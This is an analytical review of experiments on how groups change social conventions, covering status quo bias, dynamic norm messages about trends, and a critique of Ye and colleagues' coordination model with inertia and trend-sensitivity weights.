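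Instigators tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conforming, so they seem a little like Ye and colleagues' explorers. Even in societies that changed, most instigators would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout.

### Best responses and repeated deviations

Both experiments are mainly about whether a group changes its convention. Finding inertia in individuals requires looking at their choices that depart from the best-paying option.

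Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, ran 12 sessions with 20 students each. The students chose between two options 200 times, and earned more when more of the others chose the same option. In each session, some students earned more from matching on one option, and the rest earned more from matching on the other. More than 92% of choices were myopic best responses, meaning the choice that would have paid most against what the others did in the previous round. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found that 96% of choices were myopic best responses in a similar game on networks.

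These percentages are weaker evidence for coordination without inertia than they seem, because a person who never reconsiders will also give the best response in every round as long as the best response stays the same. The two behaviors differ only in the rounds just after the best response changes. In Lim and Neary's sessions, the population moved from one region of best responses to another between 5 and 27 times in 200 rounds, so such rounds were rare in most sessions.

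The deviations seem to show inertia more clearly. Depending on the version of the game, students deviated 3% to 4% of the time in the round after a best response and 46% to 56% of the time in the round after a deviation. Lim and Neary found this dependence in every session.

But stable differences between people could produce the same numbers. Suppose 7% of students deviate 75% of the time, the other 93% deviate 2.5% of the time, and no one's choice depends on their last one. The overall deviation rate would be 7.6%, as Lim and Neary observed. Students would deviate 53% of the time after a deviation and 4% of the time after a best response. One or two stubborn people in a session of 20 would be enough to produce this pattern. The regression controls for which of the two preference groups a student belonged to, but not for other lasting differences between students.

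Some students also seem to have been stubborn on purpose. When students deviated, they mostly chose the option their own group preferred. In the first version of the game, they deviated 16% or 21% of the time, depending on their group, when their favourite option was not the best response, and 2% or 9% of the time when it was. In exit surveys, some said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current state. A further complication is that the software repeated a student's previous choice if she didn't choose within the time limit (10 seconds in most rounds).

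Mäs and Nax found little evidence that deviations clustered in time, but did find that individuals differed. One would expect this if much of the apparent inertia in the other experiment came from a few unusual people. But the two games differed. According to Lim and Neary, Mäs and Nax did not tell participants how the network was structured or what others earned, so a deviation would have been a poor signal there.

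The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether people deviate less when they would lose more by deviating, as the logit rule implies. Mäs and Nax found that they do. Lim and Neary found that deviations became rarer as the best response paid more, but did not depend on how much the deviation paid. They conclude that the logit rule fails.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the payoffs from the best response and from deviating are hard to separate in their game. For a given student and a given best response, both depend on the same count of other players, so whenever the best response pays more, deviating pays less. A student who was sensitive to how much a deviation would lose would therefore also deviate less when the best response pays more, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

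Even rare departures from best response can affect a group's outcome. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, found that participants did not follow a pure best-response rule. Human groups on tightly clustered networks did not reach the efficient outcome more often than those on random networks, although simulations had suggested they would. The simulations matched the laboratory results only after the researchers gave the simulated players the rule that participants actually used.

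### Identity and switching costs

People may also resist a new convention because of what it stands for. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues tested this around the 2020 US presidential election. Groups of 12, either all Democrats or all Republicans, played a coordination game in random pairs. The two options were labeled @ and # in some groups, and with pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump in the others. The payoffs were the same with both sets of labels.

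Once a group had a status quo, the researchers changed the payoffs of about half its members so that the alternative paid them more whatever their partners did. The other half still earned money only by matching. With neutral labels, the alternative spread quickly to people whose payoffs had not changed. This spillover reached 69% of its maximum, on a scale where zero means that the share of people choosing the alternative ended up no larger than the share whose payoffs had changed. With political labels, the spillover was indistinguishable from zero, and the groups remained in costly disagreement.

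Coordination alone can account for the result with neutral labels. In a group of 12 with six targeted members, an untargeted person faces 11 others, six of whom are targeted. If all six switch, the alternative has a 55% share among those 11, just above her threshold of one half.

The same arithmetic shows how a little resistance can stop a change. If two of the six targeted people refuse to choose the rival party's picture, the share falls to 36%, and an untargeted person does better to keep her current choice even if she doesn't care about politics. Some targeted participants did give up money by refusing to switch. Those who felt more strongly about the parties were less likely to switch, but only when the labels were political, which suggests they were attached to the option rather than to their own previous choice.

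Ehret and colleagues found one hint of something closer to inertia. Groups that had settled on their status quo faster were more resistant to the alternative later, even after allowing for the labels. This finding needs further testing, because the analysis was exploratory and groups that settle fast may differ in other ways.

Switching costs are easier to vary. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey varied them for pairs of players who had to find compatible platforms. When compatible platforms guaranteed success, higher costs made players less willing to switch at first. When success also depended on luck, a small cost reduced switching, but a large cost reduced it no further. Some players kept switching even when they knew their platforms were compatible, which is the opposite of inertia, but they did this less with experience. These results don't carry over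 directly to a population, because a pair has no majority to join and each player has a reason to let the other pay for the switch.

### What players can see

A person can follow a trend only if she can see it, and the games differ a great deal in this respect.

| Experiment | What a player sees after each round | Can she follow the trend? |
|---|---|---|
| Centola and colleagues | One partner's choice | Hardly |
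| Lim and Neary | Totals for the whole group, last round only | Yes, if she remembers the round before |
| Ye and colleagues | Shares for the whole group | Yes, by comparing rounds |

A player in the naming game could look for a trend by comparing the choices of her last six partners with those of the six before them. But even if the alternative's popularity stayed at 25%, the difference in its share between the two sets would have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. That noise would usually hide any real trend from one round to the next.

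The naming game therefore can't show whether people like options that are gaining popularity, but it does show that a new convention can take over a group whose members have almost no way of knowing that it is spreading. Lim and Neary's students had the information they needed to follow trends, but the regression has no term for a change in popularity.

Making behaviour more visible does not always help the alternative. When Andreoni and colleagues gave participants instant feedback, one society changed rapidly, but in the others people made fewer attempts to start a change than in the baseline. The researchers suggest that people who might have started a change quickly learned that most others were still choosing blue. Trend-sensitive people might react the same way to an alternative that had stopped gaining users, but so would anyone trying to guess what the others would do next.

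## Experiments on default choices and on messages about trends

Psychologists had studied inertia and trend sensitivity before Ye and colleagues' board game, mostly by asking people a question or giving them a message to read, without a group to coordinate with. The evidence on inertia from these experiments is older and has held up fairly well. The evidence on trends began with striking results in 2017, but later studies have mostly found small effects or none.

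### Keeping what is already in place

In the classic experiment on inertia, reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 unpaid students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, students decided how a safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. In the neutral version, they chose among four splits. In the other versions, they read that the commission was already using one of the four and could either keep it or change it.

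| Split (cars–roads) | Chosen in the neutral version | Chosen when already in place | Chosen when another split was in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 18% | 52% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 21% | 37% | 6% |
| 50–50 | 21% | 32% | 24% |
| 30–70 | 39% | 54% | 28% |

Every split did best when it was the one in place. Some of these percentages come from as few as 19 students, so they are rough, but most of the other questions gave a similar pattern. Pooling the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised them with two equations:

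share choosing an option that is in place = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

share choosing it when another option is in place = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version.

It is as if 17% of students kept the option already in place and the rest chose as they would have in the neutral version. If two options would otherwise split the vote evenly, the one already in place gets about 59%.

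That gap of 17 percentage points can be compared directly with the group game, where a player's own last choice added 36 points to the chance of making it again. The effect may be larger in the game partly because the bonus rewarded consistency. The students also had less reason to feel attached to the existing budget, because the commission had chosen it.

This last difference matters for a model of conventions because the budget question measures a preference for the established option, not inertia as defined here. Such a preference would draw converts back to the old convention.

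Samuelson and Zeckhauser also tested the effect of people's own earlier choices. Students chose a fleet of aircraft to lease for one year and then for the next, and changing the fleet cost nothing. Some read a good economic forecast for the first year and a bad one for the second, and others read them in the opposite order. In the version with the clearest results, 87% of students leased a large fleet when the good forecast was for the first year, but only 66% did when it was for the second. With the bad forecast, 62% leased a large fleet in the first year and 79% in the second.

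This is better evidence of inertia than a count of repeated choices, because the order of the forecasts pushed students towards different first choices regardless of their tastes. But the first forecast may also have affected their view of the economy in the second year. Two other versions of the task gave no significant difference, and in one of them the results went in the opposite direction to the one expected from inertia.

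Records of real decisions show much stronger persistence. Only 3% to 4% of Harvard employees changed their health plan in a typical year. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 12% of recent enrollees. Many of the long-standing Blue Cross members would presumably have picked another plan if they had chosen afresh.

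But some of them may have stayed to keep their doctors. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that preserved the choice of physician, 466 of its members switched to it within a year, far more than switched to any rival plan. This looks more like reluctance to lose a doctor than attachment to the previous choice. A health plan is also not a convention, since its value to one employee barely depends on how many colleagues have it.

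### Why people stay with an existing option

Some of the explanations that Samuelson and Zeckhauser discuss are rational. Switching can be expensive, an unfamiliar option can disappoint, and comparing alternatives takes effort. The questionnaire removed most switching costs, but a student could still reasonably assume that the commission had good reasons for its budget. With conventions, a similar inference that something must work because so many people use it would be a response to popularity, which the pure coordination model already includes.

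Other explanations involve errors of judgement. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so what they would give up by switching matters more to them than what they would gain. They also start from an existing number and adjust it too little. When asked to share water during a drought, students gave a town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous allocation was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000.

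People may also feel committed to what they have done before. They want to justify the time or money they have spent, look consistent, and avoid regret, which tends to be stronger when a bad result follows from acting than from doing nothing. This commitment should grow with time. If it is the main cause of inertia, it is wrong to model inertia with one fixed strength, which would make a person no more attached to a greeting after ten years than after two days.

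A preregistered replication, *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021), supports the basic effect. The researchers repeated four of the original questions with American participants recruited online, 311 in a first round and 316 a year later. In the questions about the safety budget, an investment portfolio and a college job, participants were more likely to choose an option if it was the existing one. The odds of choosing a given split of the budget were at least 2.5 times as high when that split was already in place as when another one was.

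The fourth question, about the colour of a new car, showed little or no effect. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people know which colours they like, can change the order easily and face no uncertainty about what they will get. The bias was also weaker in the original study when people had a strong preference. The products in the board game, Eta and Tao, had meaningless names and equal value, so the game may have been unusually likely to show inertia.

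The replication tested only the wording of the questions and left out the aircraft task. That task is the part of the 1988 study closest to inertia in the sense used here, and its only results are still the original, mixed ones.

### "30% have started to"

Research on trends usually compares two messages about the same behaviour. A static norm message gives the share of people who do something now, and a dynamic norm message, or trend message, describes a change.

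*Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (Sparkman and Walton, 2017) reports three online and two field experiments, most of them about eating less meat. In the online experiments, some participants read a static message that 30% of people make an effort to limit how much meat they eat, while others read a trend message that 30% had started to do so in recent years. The trend message raised interest in eating less meat by 0.60 to 0.78 points on a seven-point scale. In the café experiment, 34% of lunch customers who read a trend message ordered a meatless meal, compared with 17% of those who read a static one, according to Stanford News (2017).

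The laundry experiment tested trend messages about something most residents already did. During a drought in California, signs in Stanford residences said either that most residents used full loads or that residents were changing and "now most use full loads". The trend signs had a larger effect on how people washed their clothes. Stevens, Freeman and colleagues (2026) note in *The effect of dynamic and static norm messages on physical activity behaviours* that Mortensen and colleagues (2019) also found that trend messages could encourage people to save water.

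A static message saying that only a few people do something can discourage others from doing it. A trend message may then look effective in comparison merely because it avoids this effect. Schorn (2024), in *Why should I when no one else does?*, reviewed 54 studies of messages about minority behaviour and called trend messages promising partly because they are less likely to backfire. In the café, the trend message also beat an unrelated message about social media, so discouragement from the static message can't fully explain that result.

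Participants who read the trend message expected meat eating to decline further, and this expectation seems to explain part of their greater interest in cutting down. Sparkman and Walton call this "preconformity", meaning conformity to a norm that people expect in the future. It is consistent with the interpretation that players in the group game join a rising option because they expect it to win.

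In the Association for Psychological Science's *Focusing on Changing Norms Can Spur Eco-Friendly Behavior*, Sparkman offers another explanation: a trend shows that people with a bad habit can change. A smoker may learn more from hearing that other smokers are quitting than from hearing that most people don't smoke. This should matter less for conventions that are easy to change, as in the board game, where players already knew they could vote for Tao.

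### Attempts to repeat the result

The first direct test outside the United States did not reproduce the American result. *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice* (2021) reports an experiment with 846 British meat eaters that used wording very close to the original. Average interest in eating less meat was 3.64 after the trend message and 3.68 after the static message. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.34 to 0.27, well below the 0.60 to 0.78 in the American experiments.

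The trend message may have given many British participants no new information. In a pilot survey, 63% had heard that meat consumption was falling, and in the main experiment 84% expected a decline over the next five years. Participants who read the static message could therefore have had the trend in mind too. The trend message also did not clearly change participants' forecasts. If trend messages work by changing forecasts, this would help explain why this one did not change interest either.

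The next experiment, reported in *Shifting norms, static behaviour* (Aldoh, Sparks and Harris, 2024), dealt with some of these problems. Most of its 1,294 British participants read that 33% of people had succeeded in eating less meat in at least one of several ways, and the rest read no message. Those given the trend message also read that the figure had risen every year for five years, while those given the static message read that it had stayed roughly the same. Some also saw a line graph, either flat or rising from about 20% to 33%.

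| Message | Interest in eating less meat (0–100) | Intention to eat less meat (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 47.8 |
| Static, text only | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Trend, text only | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| Static, with graph | 47.2 | 47.9 |
| Trend, with graph | 49.4 | 51.4 |

Overall, the trend messages had no advantage over the static ones. The text-only trend message did worse than the text-only static one, which nobody had predicted. Adding a graph clearly improved the trend message, but most of that gain just made up for this deficit. When both messages had graphs, the trend message was only 2 to 3 points ahead, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A week later, people who had read about the trend had not cut their self-reported meat consumption any more than the others.

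This study deserves extra weight because it was a registered report, in which reviewers accept the plan before they know the results. Chambers (2023), in *No short-term benefit of a dynamic norm intervention*, confirms that the team collected the data only after that acceptance, so a disappointing result could not have prevented publication.

Results from real restaurants and longer trials are mixed. Aldoh and colleagues describe four later field experiments by Sparkman's team in which trend messages modestly increased vegetarian orders, though not always significantly, but seemed to reduce them at a fine-dining Italian restaurant. In another trial, a trend appeal lowered self-reported meat eating for five months, but a follow-up with a representative American sample found no such effect.

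### Exercise and the meaning of "trend"

Stevens and colleagues expected trend messages to work best for exercise too, but found the reverse. In their first experiment, 105 Australian students twice cycled as far as they could in two minutes. Between the attempts, the researchers told one group that their distance was 10% below average, and another that students usually went 10% further the second time. The first group improved by 44 metres and the second by 7, while a third group, which received no message, did 21 metres worse. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant.

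The second experiment had 163 participants aged 65 or over. One group read a static message that 79% of older adults exercise regularly, another read a trend message that 79% exercise more regularly than they did at 55, and a third read no message. A week later, the average activity score had risen from 32 to 38 in the static group and fallen from 42 to 37 in the trend group. This time the difference between the two groups' changes was significant. But the two groups finished almost level, so that difference comes largely from their starting scores. An unusually active week before the experiment could also explain some of the trend group's fall.

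These results provide little evidence about trend sensitivity in conventions. "Most people do better the second time" describes the effect of practice, and "more regularly than at 55" describes how individuals change with age. Neither means that an option is gaining users. The static messages gave people a target or told them that a large majority was exercising, which is a strong appeal to popularity. The experiments do show that mentioning change does not automatically make a message more effective than a static one.

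### The average effect

The broadest summary so far is *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 79 studies of environmental behaviour from 49 articles. It found overall effects between r = .03 and r = .10.

Here *r* is the correlation between the message people received and how they responded, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variation in responses associated with the message, which is about 0.1% for *r* = .03 and 1% for *r* = .10.

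If about a quarter of customers order a meatless lunch and equal numbers read each message, r = .03 means that the share ordering one differs by about 3 percentage points between the two groups, and r = .10 means that it differs by about 9. The 17-point difference in the original café experiment corresponds to an r of about .19, about twice the .10 at the top of the range.

Wording made a difference. Messages did better when they

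- described people in general rather than a specific group;
- described a move away from a harmful behaviour rather than towards a good one;
- put people at the centre ("more people are eating less meat") rather than the behaviour alone ("meat consumption is falling");
- described change over a shorter period;
- said that people approved of the behaviour as well as doing it.

The advantage of shorter periods is the most relevant finding for conventions, because the same growth in less time is a steeper trend. This advantage suggests that people respond to the speed of a change and not only to the word "changing". However, the studies that used shorter periods may have differed in other ways, so an experiment should vary only the period to test this.

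### Messages compared with the group game

An r of .03 to .10 can't be compared directly with the trend coefficient of 0.31 from the group game, because the two numbers have different units. In the game, one player's switch raised the predicted chance of choosing the rising option by about 3 percentage points. For a choice that half of people make anyway, r = .03 to .10 amounts to 3 to 10 points. On this rough conversion, an average message has about the same effect as one to four players changing their votes.

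The gap is wider than this suggests, because messages often describe large changes. If the share of people with a behaviour had risen from 0% to 30%, a coefficient of 0.31 would predict a rise of 9 percentage points, near the top of the range in the meta-analysis. The British experiments found no overall advantage. A message also has its effect only once, whereas players saw a new result every round.

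Payment is probably the most important difference. The bonus gave players a reason to forecast the winner, whereas a diner gains little from guessing what other people will eat in five years. If most of the game's trend effect came from forecasting, the effect should be smaller without payment, which is roughly what the message studies show.

The players' information was also hard to miss or doubt, because they had just watched real votes change on a screen that showed little else. Survey participants read a sentence about strangers, which they may skim, disbelieve or already know. It is less clear whether the players responded more because the others were in their own small group, since messages about people in general worked better than messages about specific groups.

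Voting for Tao instead of Eta also required no sacrifice, while eating less meat means giving up something many people enjoy. The trend may appeal to someone, but not enough to change what she eats for lunch.

Part of the gap may come from the difference in methods. Researchers assigned the messages at random, so a difference between groups is good evidence that the message caused it. The game's coefficient comes from a regression, so anything else that made players switch while an option was rising could have inflated it.

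None of these results gives a modeller a number to use for a real population. The average r combines interest, intentions and behaviour, and it comes from messages that described different amounts of growth, sometimes without giving a figure. A modeller needs to know how much a person's chance of switching changes with each point of growth, at a given level of popularity. Most of the behaviours studied were also not conventions. A meatless lunch, for example, is worth much the same to a diner whatever other customers order.

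The coefficient of 0.31 has the right form, but its value depends on the length of a round, which was about a minute. Suppose a new spelling gains 30 percentage points over five years. If a round corresponds to five years, the coefficient adds 9 points to a writer's chance of using the spelling. If a round corresponds to one year, it adds about 2 points, and if it corresponds to a day, practically nothing. We cannot tell from the game which length is right. The choice of length matters more if, as some models imply, even a small sensitivity to trends can tip a population.

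## A model with inertia and trend sensitivity, fitted to the experiment

Ye and colleagues added two terms, one for inertia and one for trend sensitivity, to the payoffs of the coordination game. The University of Groningen's *How a commited minority can change society* (2021) describes the resulting model as three rules: people side with the majority, repeat their own last vote, and join whichever option is gaining support. The team chose a weight for each rule so that simulated players would switch about as often as the participants in the board game did.

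### The payoff function

Write *p* for the alternative's share among the other players, *x* for a person's own last choice (1 for the alternative, 0 for the status quo), and Δ for the change in *p* since the round before. In the model,

payoff from the alternative = *bp* + *kx* + *r*(1 + Δ)/2

payoff from the status quo = *b*(1 − *p*) + *k*(1 − *x*) + *r*(1 − Δ)/2.

The *b* terms describe the ordinary coordination game with two equally good options. The *k* terms represent inertia by giving a bonus of *k* to whichever option the person chose last time. The *r* terms represent trend sensitivity. If the alternative's share hasn't changed, both options get *r*/2. If its share has risen, the alternative gets more than *r*/2 and the status quo gets less.

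Under the logit rule, only the difference between the two payoffs matters. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the alternative's lead:

lead = *b*(2*p* − 1) + *k*(2*x* − 1) + *r*Δ.

The chance of choosing the alternative is then 1/(1 + exp(−β × lead)). Popularity lowers this chance until half of the others use the alternative. Inertia adds *k* to the lead for someone who already uses the alternative and subtracts *k* for someone who doesn't. The trend term is zero when the alternative's share is steady.

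"Payoff" here means whatever draws a person to an option. The bonus required a unanimous vote, so the *b* term describes how participants behaved, not how they were paid.

The three weights add up to 1. As Ye and Zino point out, for any one person this only fixes the scale of the weights, because β sets the overall strength of the three terms. The same formula represents members of the committed minority, who have *k* = 1 and infinite β and so repeat their first choice forever.

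Ye and colleagues deliberately kept the formula simple. It assumes that everyone sees everyone else and that all players choose at the same time. It uses only the last two rounds, and it gives a trend the same weight after an option has won a majority as before. They suggest adding a payoff advantage to study alternatives that are better than the status quo. If the relative advantage α worked as it does in the coordination game, the first term would become *b*[(2 + α)*p* − 1].

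### Sorting people into two classes

Ye and colleagues divided the 138 regular participants into explorers and non-explorers and used one set of weights for each group. A model with separate weights for each of the 148 participants would have had far too many parameters for such short records.

To classify a participant, they counted *m*, her switches to an option that a minority of the other players were using, and *M*, her switches to the majority's option. They also counted all her switches, *s*, leaving out one if the group ended up on the alternative. With *T* for the number of rounds until the regular participants agreed (24 if they never did), her score is

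score = *s*/*T* + *m* − *M*/2.

She is an explorer if she joined a minority at least once and her score is above zero, and a non-explorer otherwise. A switch to the majority counts half as much as a switch to a minority because, according to the social psychology the researchers cite, leaving an established majority takes more effort than conforming to one.

Here is how the rule treats three invented participants in groups that agree on the alternative after 12 rounds:

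| Behaviour | *m* | *M* | Score | Class | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the bots early and stays | 1 | 0 | 1 | Explorer | 0% |
| Waits for a majority, then joins it | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Non-explorer | 0% |
| Joins the bots, goes back, later joins the majority | 1 | 2 | 0.17 | Explorer | 17% |

The first participant shows that an explorer need not switch often. The rule classified 85 participants as explorers and 53 as non-explorers, but only 49 participants had a switching rate above 4.6%. At least 36 explorers therefore had rates of 4.6% or less, and many of them probably switched once early on and then kept the same choice.

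The rule also applies to switches in either direction. Returning to the status quo after most of the group has left it counts towards being an explorer just as much as trying the alternative early, because both are switches to the minority choice.

A more serious problem is that the rule sorts people by what they happened to do. Suppose everyone were identical, with a 10% chance per round of joining the bots, and the bots remained in the minority for eight rounds. About 57% of people would join at least once and 43% never would. The rule would label most of those who joined explorers and all of the others non-explorers, although only luck separated them. The label also depends on the rest of the group, because a person who would have tried the alternative has no chance to join a minority if other people turn it into a majority first.

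The participants probably did differ in their tendencies, since some switched many times and others hardly ever. But part of the gap between the two classes comes from sorting participants into classes.

### The fitted weights

The fit gave β = 7.8 for everyone, with these weights:

| | Coordination (*b*) | Inertia (*k*) | Trend sensitivity (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
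| Non-explorers | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that trends affect explorers more than inertia does, while the reverse is true of non-explorers. That describes the weights fairly, but the weights multiply terms of very different sizes. Inertia applies in full in every round, while the trend term is *r* times the latest change, which is usually small. For an explorer who uses the status quo, the trend outweighs inertia only if the alternative gains more than 0.10/0.42, or about 24 percentage points, in one round. On a board of 12, at least three of the 11 others would have to switch at once. For a non-explorer, the trend can never outweigh inertia, because even a jump from 0% to 100% would add only 0.16.

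Popularity also has a larger effect than *b* alone would suggest, because *p* is multiplied by 2*b* in the lead. One extra percentage point of popularity moves an explorer's lead by 0.0096, and one point of recent growth moves it by 0.0042. The fitted explorers therefore choose as if they cared only about popularity and expected 44% of the latest rise to happen again, compared with 19% for non-explorers. The regression on the same experiment implied 58%, so even the fitted explorers are less sensitive to trends, relative to popularity, than the regression implied.

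### What the weights mean for a choice

An explorer who used the status quo in the last round and sees 25% of the others using the alternative, with no recent change, has a lead of 0.48 × (−0.5) − 0.10 = −0.34. Multiplying this by 7.8 gives −2.65, which the logit rule converts to a 6.6% chance of switching. For a non-explorer in the same situation, the lead is 0.42 × (−0.5) − 0.42 = −0.63 and the chance of switching is 0.7%.

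Other cases for someone who used the status quo last time:

| Others using the alternative | Recent change | Explorer switches | Non-explorer switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| 35% | none | 13% | 1.4% |
| 35% | up 10 points | 17% | 1.6% |
| 50% | none | 31% | 3.6% |
| 50% | up 25 points | 51% | 4.9% |
| 75% | none | 75% | 16% |
| 100% | none | 95% | 50% |

A rise in the share from 25% to 35% increases an explorer's chance of switching by about 10 percentage points. Roughly 6 of these come from the higher share itself and the other 4 from the recent rise. The same change hardly affects a non-explorer.

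Without a trend, an explorer is equally likely to choose either option when about 60% of the others use the alternative. A non-explorer reaches that point only at 100%, so even after everyone else has settled on the new convention, a non-explorer still has a 50% chance of choosing the old one each round. That seems like a lot of inertia for a game in which holding out cost money, though a few participants in the experiment did hold out to the end.

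A real advantage for the alternative would lower both figures. If it were worth twice as much as the status quo and α entered the formula as suggested above, an explorer would be indifferent at about 40% and a non-explorer at 67%.

Among people who have already adopted the alternative, non-explorers are more likely than explorers to choose it again. At 25% with no trend, an explorer who chose it last time has a 25% chance of repeating that choice, compared with 84% for a non-explorer. So the model's explorers try the alternative but mostly go back, while its non-explorers rarely try it but tend to stay with it once they have.

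These numbers give predictions for a group with three bots, six explorers and three non-explorers. When the bots switch to the alternative, its share rises from 9% to 27%. An explorer then has a 13% chance of following them in the next round, compared with 8% at the same share without the rise. A non-explorer has about a 1% chance. The probability that at least one of the nine people follows them is 58%.

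Suppose exactly one explorer switches to the alternative. The others now see four of 11 players using it, and the chance that at least one of them joins her in the next round is about 65%. She still sees only the three bots using it, with no new rise, so she has a 72% chance of switching back. Whether the group tips depends on enough people switching at about the same time.

### How the team chose the weights

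The researchers first set aside four of the 20 groups, in which at least one participant had missed more than a fifth of the rounds and more than a third of the recruits had behaved irregularly. The other 16 groups contained 119 regular participants, 74 of them explorers and 45 non-explorers. For each of these groups, they simulated a copy with the same numbers of bots, stand-ins, stubborn players, explorers and non-explorers.

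They then looked for the parameters that made the simulated switching rates most like the real ones, running each copy 1,000 times. They compared only four numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the switching rate in each class:

cost = |error in explorers' mean| + 0.5 × |error in non-explorers' mean| + |error in explorers' standard deviation| + 1.5 × |error in non-explorers' standard deviation|.

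The coefficients give the two classes equal weight overall. They give the non-explorers' mean less weight than the non-explorers' standard deviation because the mean was close to zero and therefore not very informative.

The search had five free parameters: β, and two weights for each class, since the third weight follows from the other two. Four numbers are too few to determine five parameters, so quite different combinations can fit about equally well. The article reports a single best value for each parameter without a margin of error, and the second decimal place of a weight such as 0.42 is unreliable.

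The model would have six free parameters if each class had its own β. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 is harmless for one person, but with a shared β it assumes that the combined strength of the three influences is the same for explorers and non-explorers. If non-explorers also paid closer attention to popularity, for example, the model could only fit this by shifting weight between terms.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the cost function may have several minima. The cost at the best one they found is 28% lower than at the second best. A perfect fit would have zero cost, which would be 100% lower, so the model did not reproduce all four numbers exactly, even with a parameter to spare. The mismatch may be tiny, since random variation between simulations and the spacing of the grid would produce some error in any case.

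The grid also had about 1.4 billion points, with β in steps of 0.2 up to 10 and the weights in steps of 0.01. Running 16,000 simulated games at each point would take more than 20 trillion games, so the team presumably covered only part of the grid in full, and a better combination might lie elsewhere.

The sorting causes another problem. Real explorers have, by definition, joined a minority at least once. Simulated explorers are players assigned the explorer weights, and some of them will never join a minority in a short game. As described, the procedure did not apply the classification rule to the simulated players before comparing them with the real ones. This probably exaggerates the difference between the classes, because the weights are fitted to a contrast that the sorting partly created. Applying the same rule to the simulated players would be a simple correction.

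### What switching rates leave out

As I read the method, its most important weakness is that a switching rate does not show when people switch.

The calibration can be identical for groups that change their convention at very different times. In one hypothetical group of nine people and three bots, four people join the bots as soon as they see them and stay, which creates a majority, and the other five follow one round later. In a second such group, all nine people keep the status quo for 20 rounds, which is most of the game, and then switch in the same way. Both groups have four explorers and five non-explorers, and everyone has a switching rate of zero because the final switch doesn't count.

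It has trouble separating inertia from coordination for the same reason. A non-explorer has a 0.7% chance of switching when 25% of the others use the alternative. A person with no inertia or trend sensitivity and a β of 9.8 would have the same chance. Later, when 75% of the others use the alternative, the first has a 16% chance of switching and the second a 99% chance. But that late switch is usually a person's last, which her switching rate excludes. The rate reflects the difference only indirectly, for instance when a holdout prolongs the game and gives the others more time to change their minds.

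The team did not fit the weights to the timing of change, so a realistic delay in the simulations would be some evidence for the model and not just a product of the fitting.

### Why the regression predicts more early switching

The regression and the model describe the same experiment, but they disagree about people who use the status quo while the alternative is still rare. These are their predictions for the chance of choosing the alternative when there is no trend:

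| Last choice | Others using the alternative | Regression | Model, explorer | Model, non-explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 25% | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| Status quo | 50% | 34% | 31% | 4% |
| Status quo | 75% | 47% | 75% | 16% |
| Alternative | 25% | 57% | 25% | 84% |
| Alternative | 50% | 70% | 69% | 96% |

With 62% explorers, the same share as among the regular participants, the model's average for the first row is about 4%, a fifth of what the regression predicts. At 75% the average is 53%, close to the regression's 47%. So the model and the regression differ mainly in the early stage, when a few extra converts matter most.

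Some of the gap comes from the regression, which fits a straight line to behaviour that probably follows an S-shaped curve. Such a line tends to be too high where the curve is still nearly flat. The regression also predicts the behaviour of an average participant, but people still using the status quo tend to like the alternative less than average, because those who like it more are more likely to have switched already. The true rate of early switching among those who remain is therefore probably below 21%.

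The rest may come from the model. Many explorers switched once early on and never went back, and the calibration recorded them as people who did not switch. Low switching rates could mean that explorers rarely join a minority, or that they join readily and then stay until the group agrees. The fitted weights describe the first kind of explorer, with a 7% chance of joining a minority of 25% and a 75% chance of going back. The regression is closer to the second. If the second description is better, the model has too little early switching and explorers should have more inertia than 0.10.

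It is hard to say how much each of these contributes. The true figure may well lie between 4% and 21%, and where it falls in that range makes a large difference to how soon a group changes.

### Robustness checks and a more direct fit

Ye and colleagues repeated the calibration with all 20 groups, including the four they had left out, and report that the exclusion did not affect the parameters or the main features of the simulations. They also ran simulations with the parameters from the second-best minimum. Their general conclusions stayed the same when they defined take-off as 35% or 45% of the population instead of 40%.

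The first check, refitting with more groups, is reassuring about the excluded groups, but it uses the same sorting rule and the same four numbers, so it would reproduce any error that comes from either. The second-best minimum is a more useful test of whether the conclusions depend on these particular weights, though two points are little evidence about all the other combinations that might fit almost as well.

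Gao, Zino and Ye (2024), in *Effect of network structure and committed minority placement in promoting social diffusion*, kept the weights from the 2021 study but placed the simulated players on networks, where they coordinate only with their neighbours. They call the model "experimentally-proven", which is too strong. Participants in the board game saw the votes of the whole group, so the experiment provides no evidence of how people weigh their neighbours' choices against a trend in the wider population.

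A better fit would not even require simulations. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the alternative is β times the lead:

log odds = β*b*(2*p* − 1) + β*k*(2*x* − 1) + β*r*Δ.

This is a logistic regression with three predictors and no constant. An analyst could estimate the three coefficients from every vote in *lzino90/diffusion*. The coefficients add up to β because the weights add up to 1, so dividing each coefficient by β gives *b*, *k* and *r*. The published weights correspond to coefficients of 3.7, 0.8 and 3.3 for explorers and 3.3, 3.3 and 1.2 for non-explorers.

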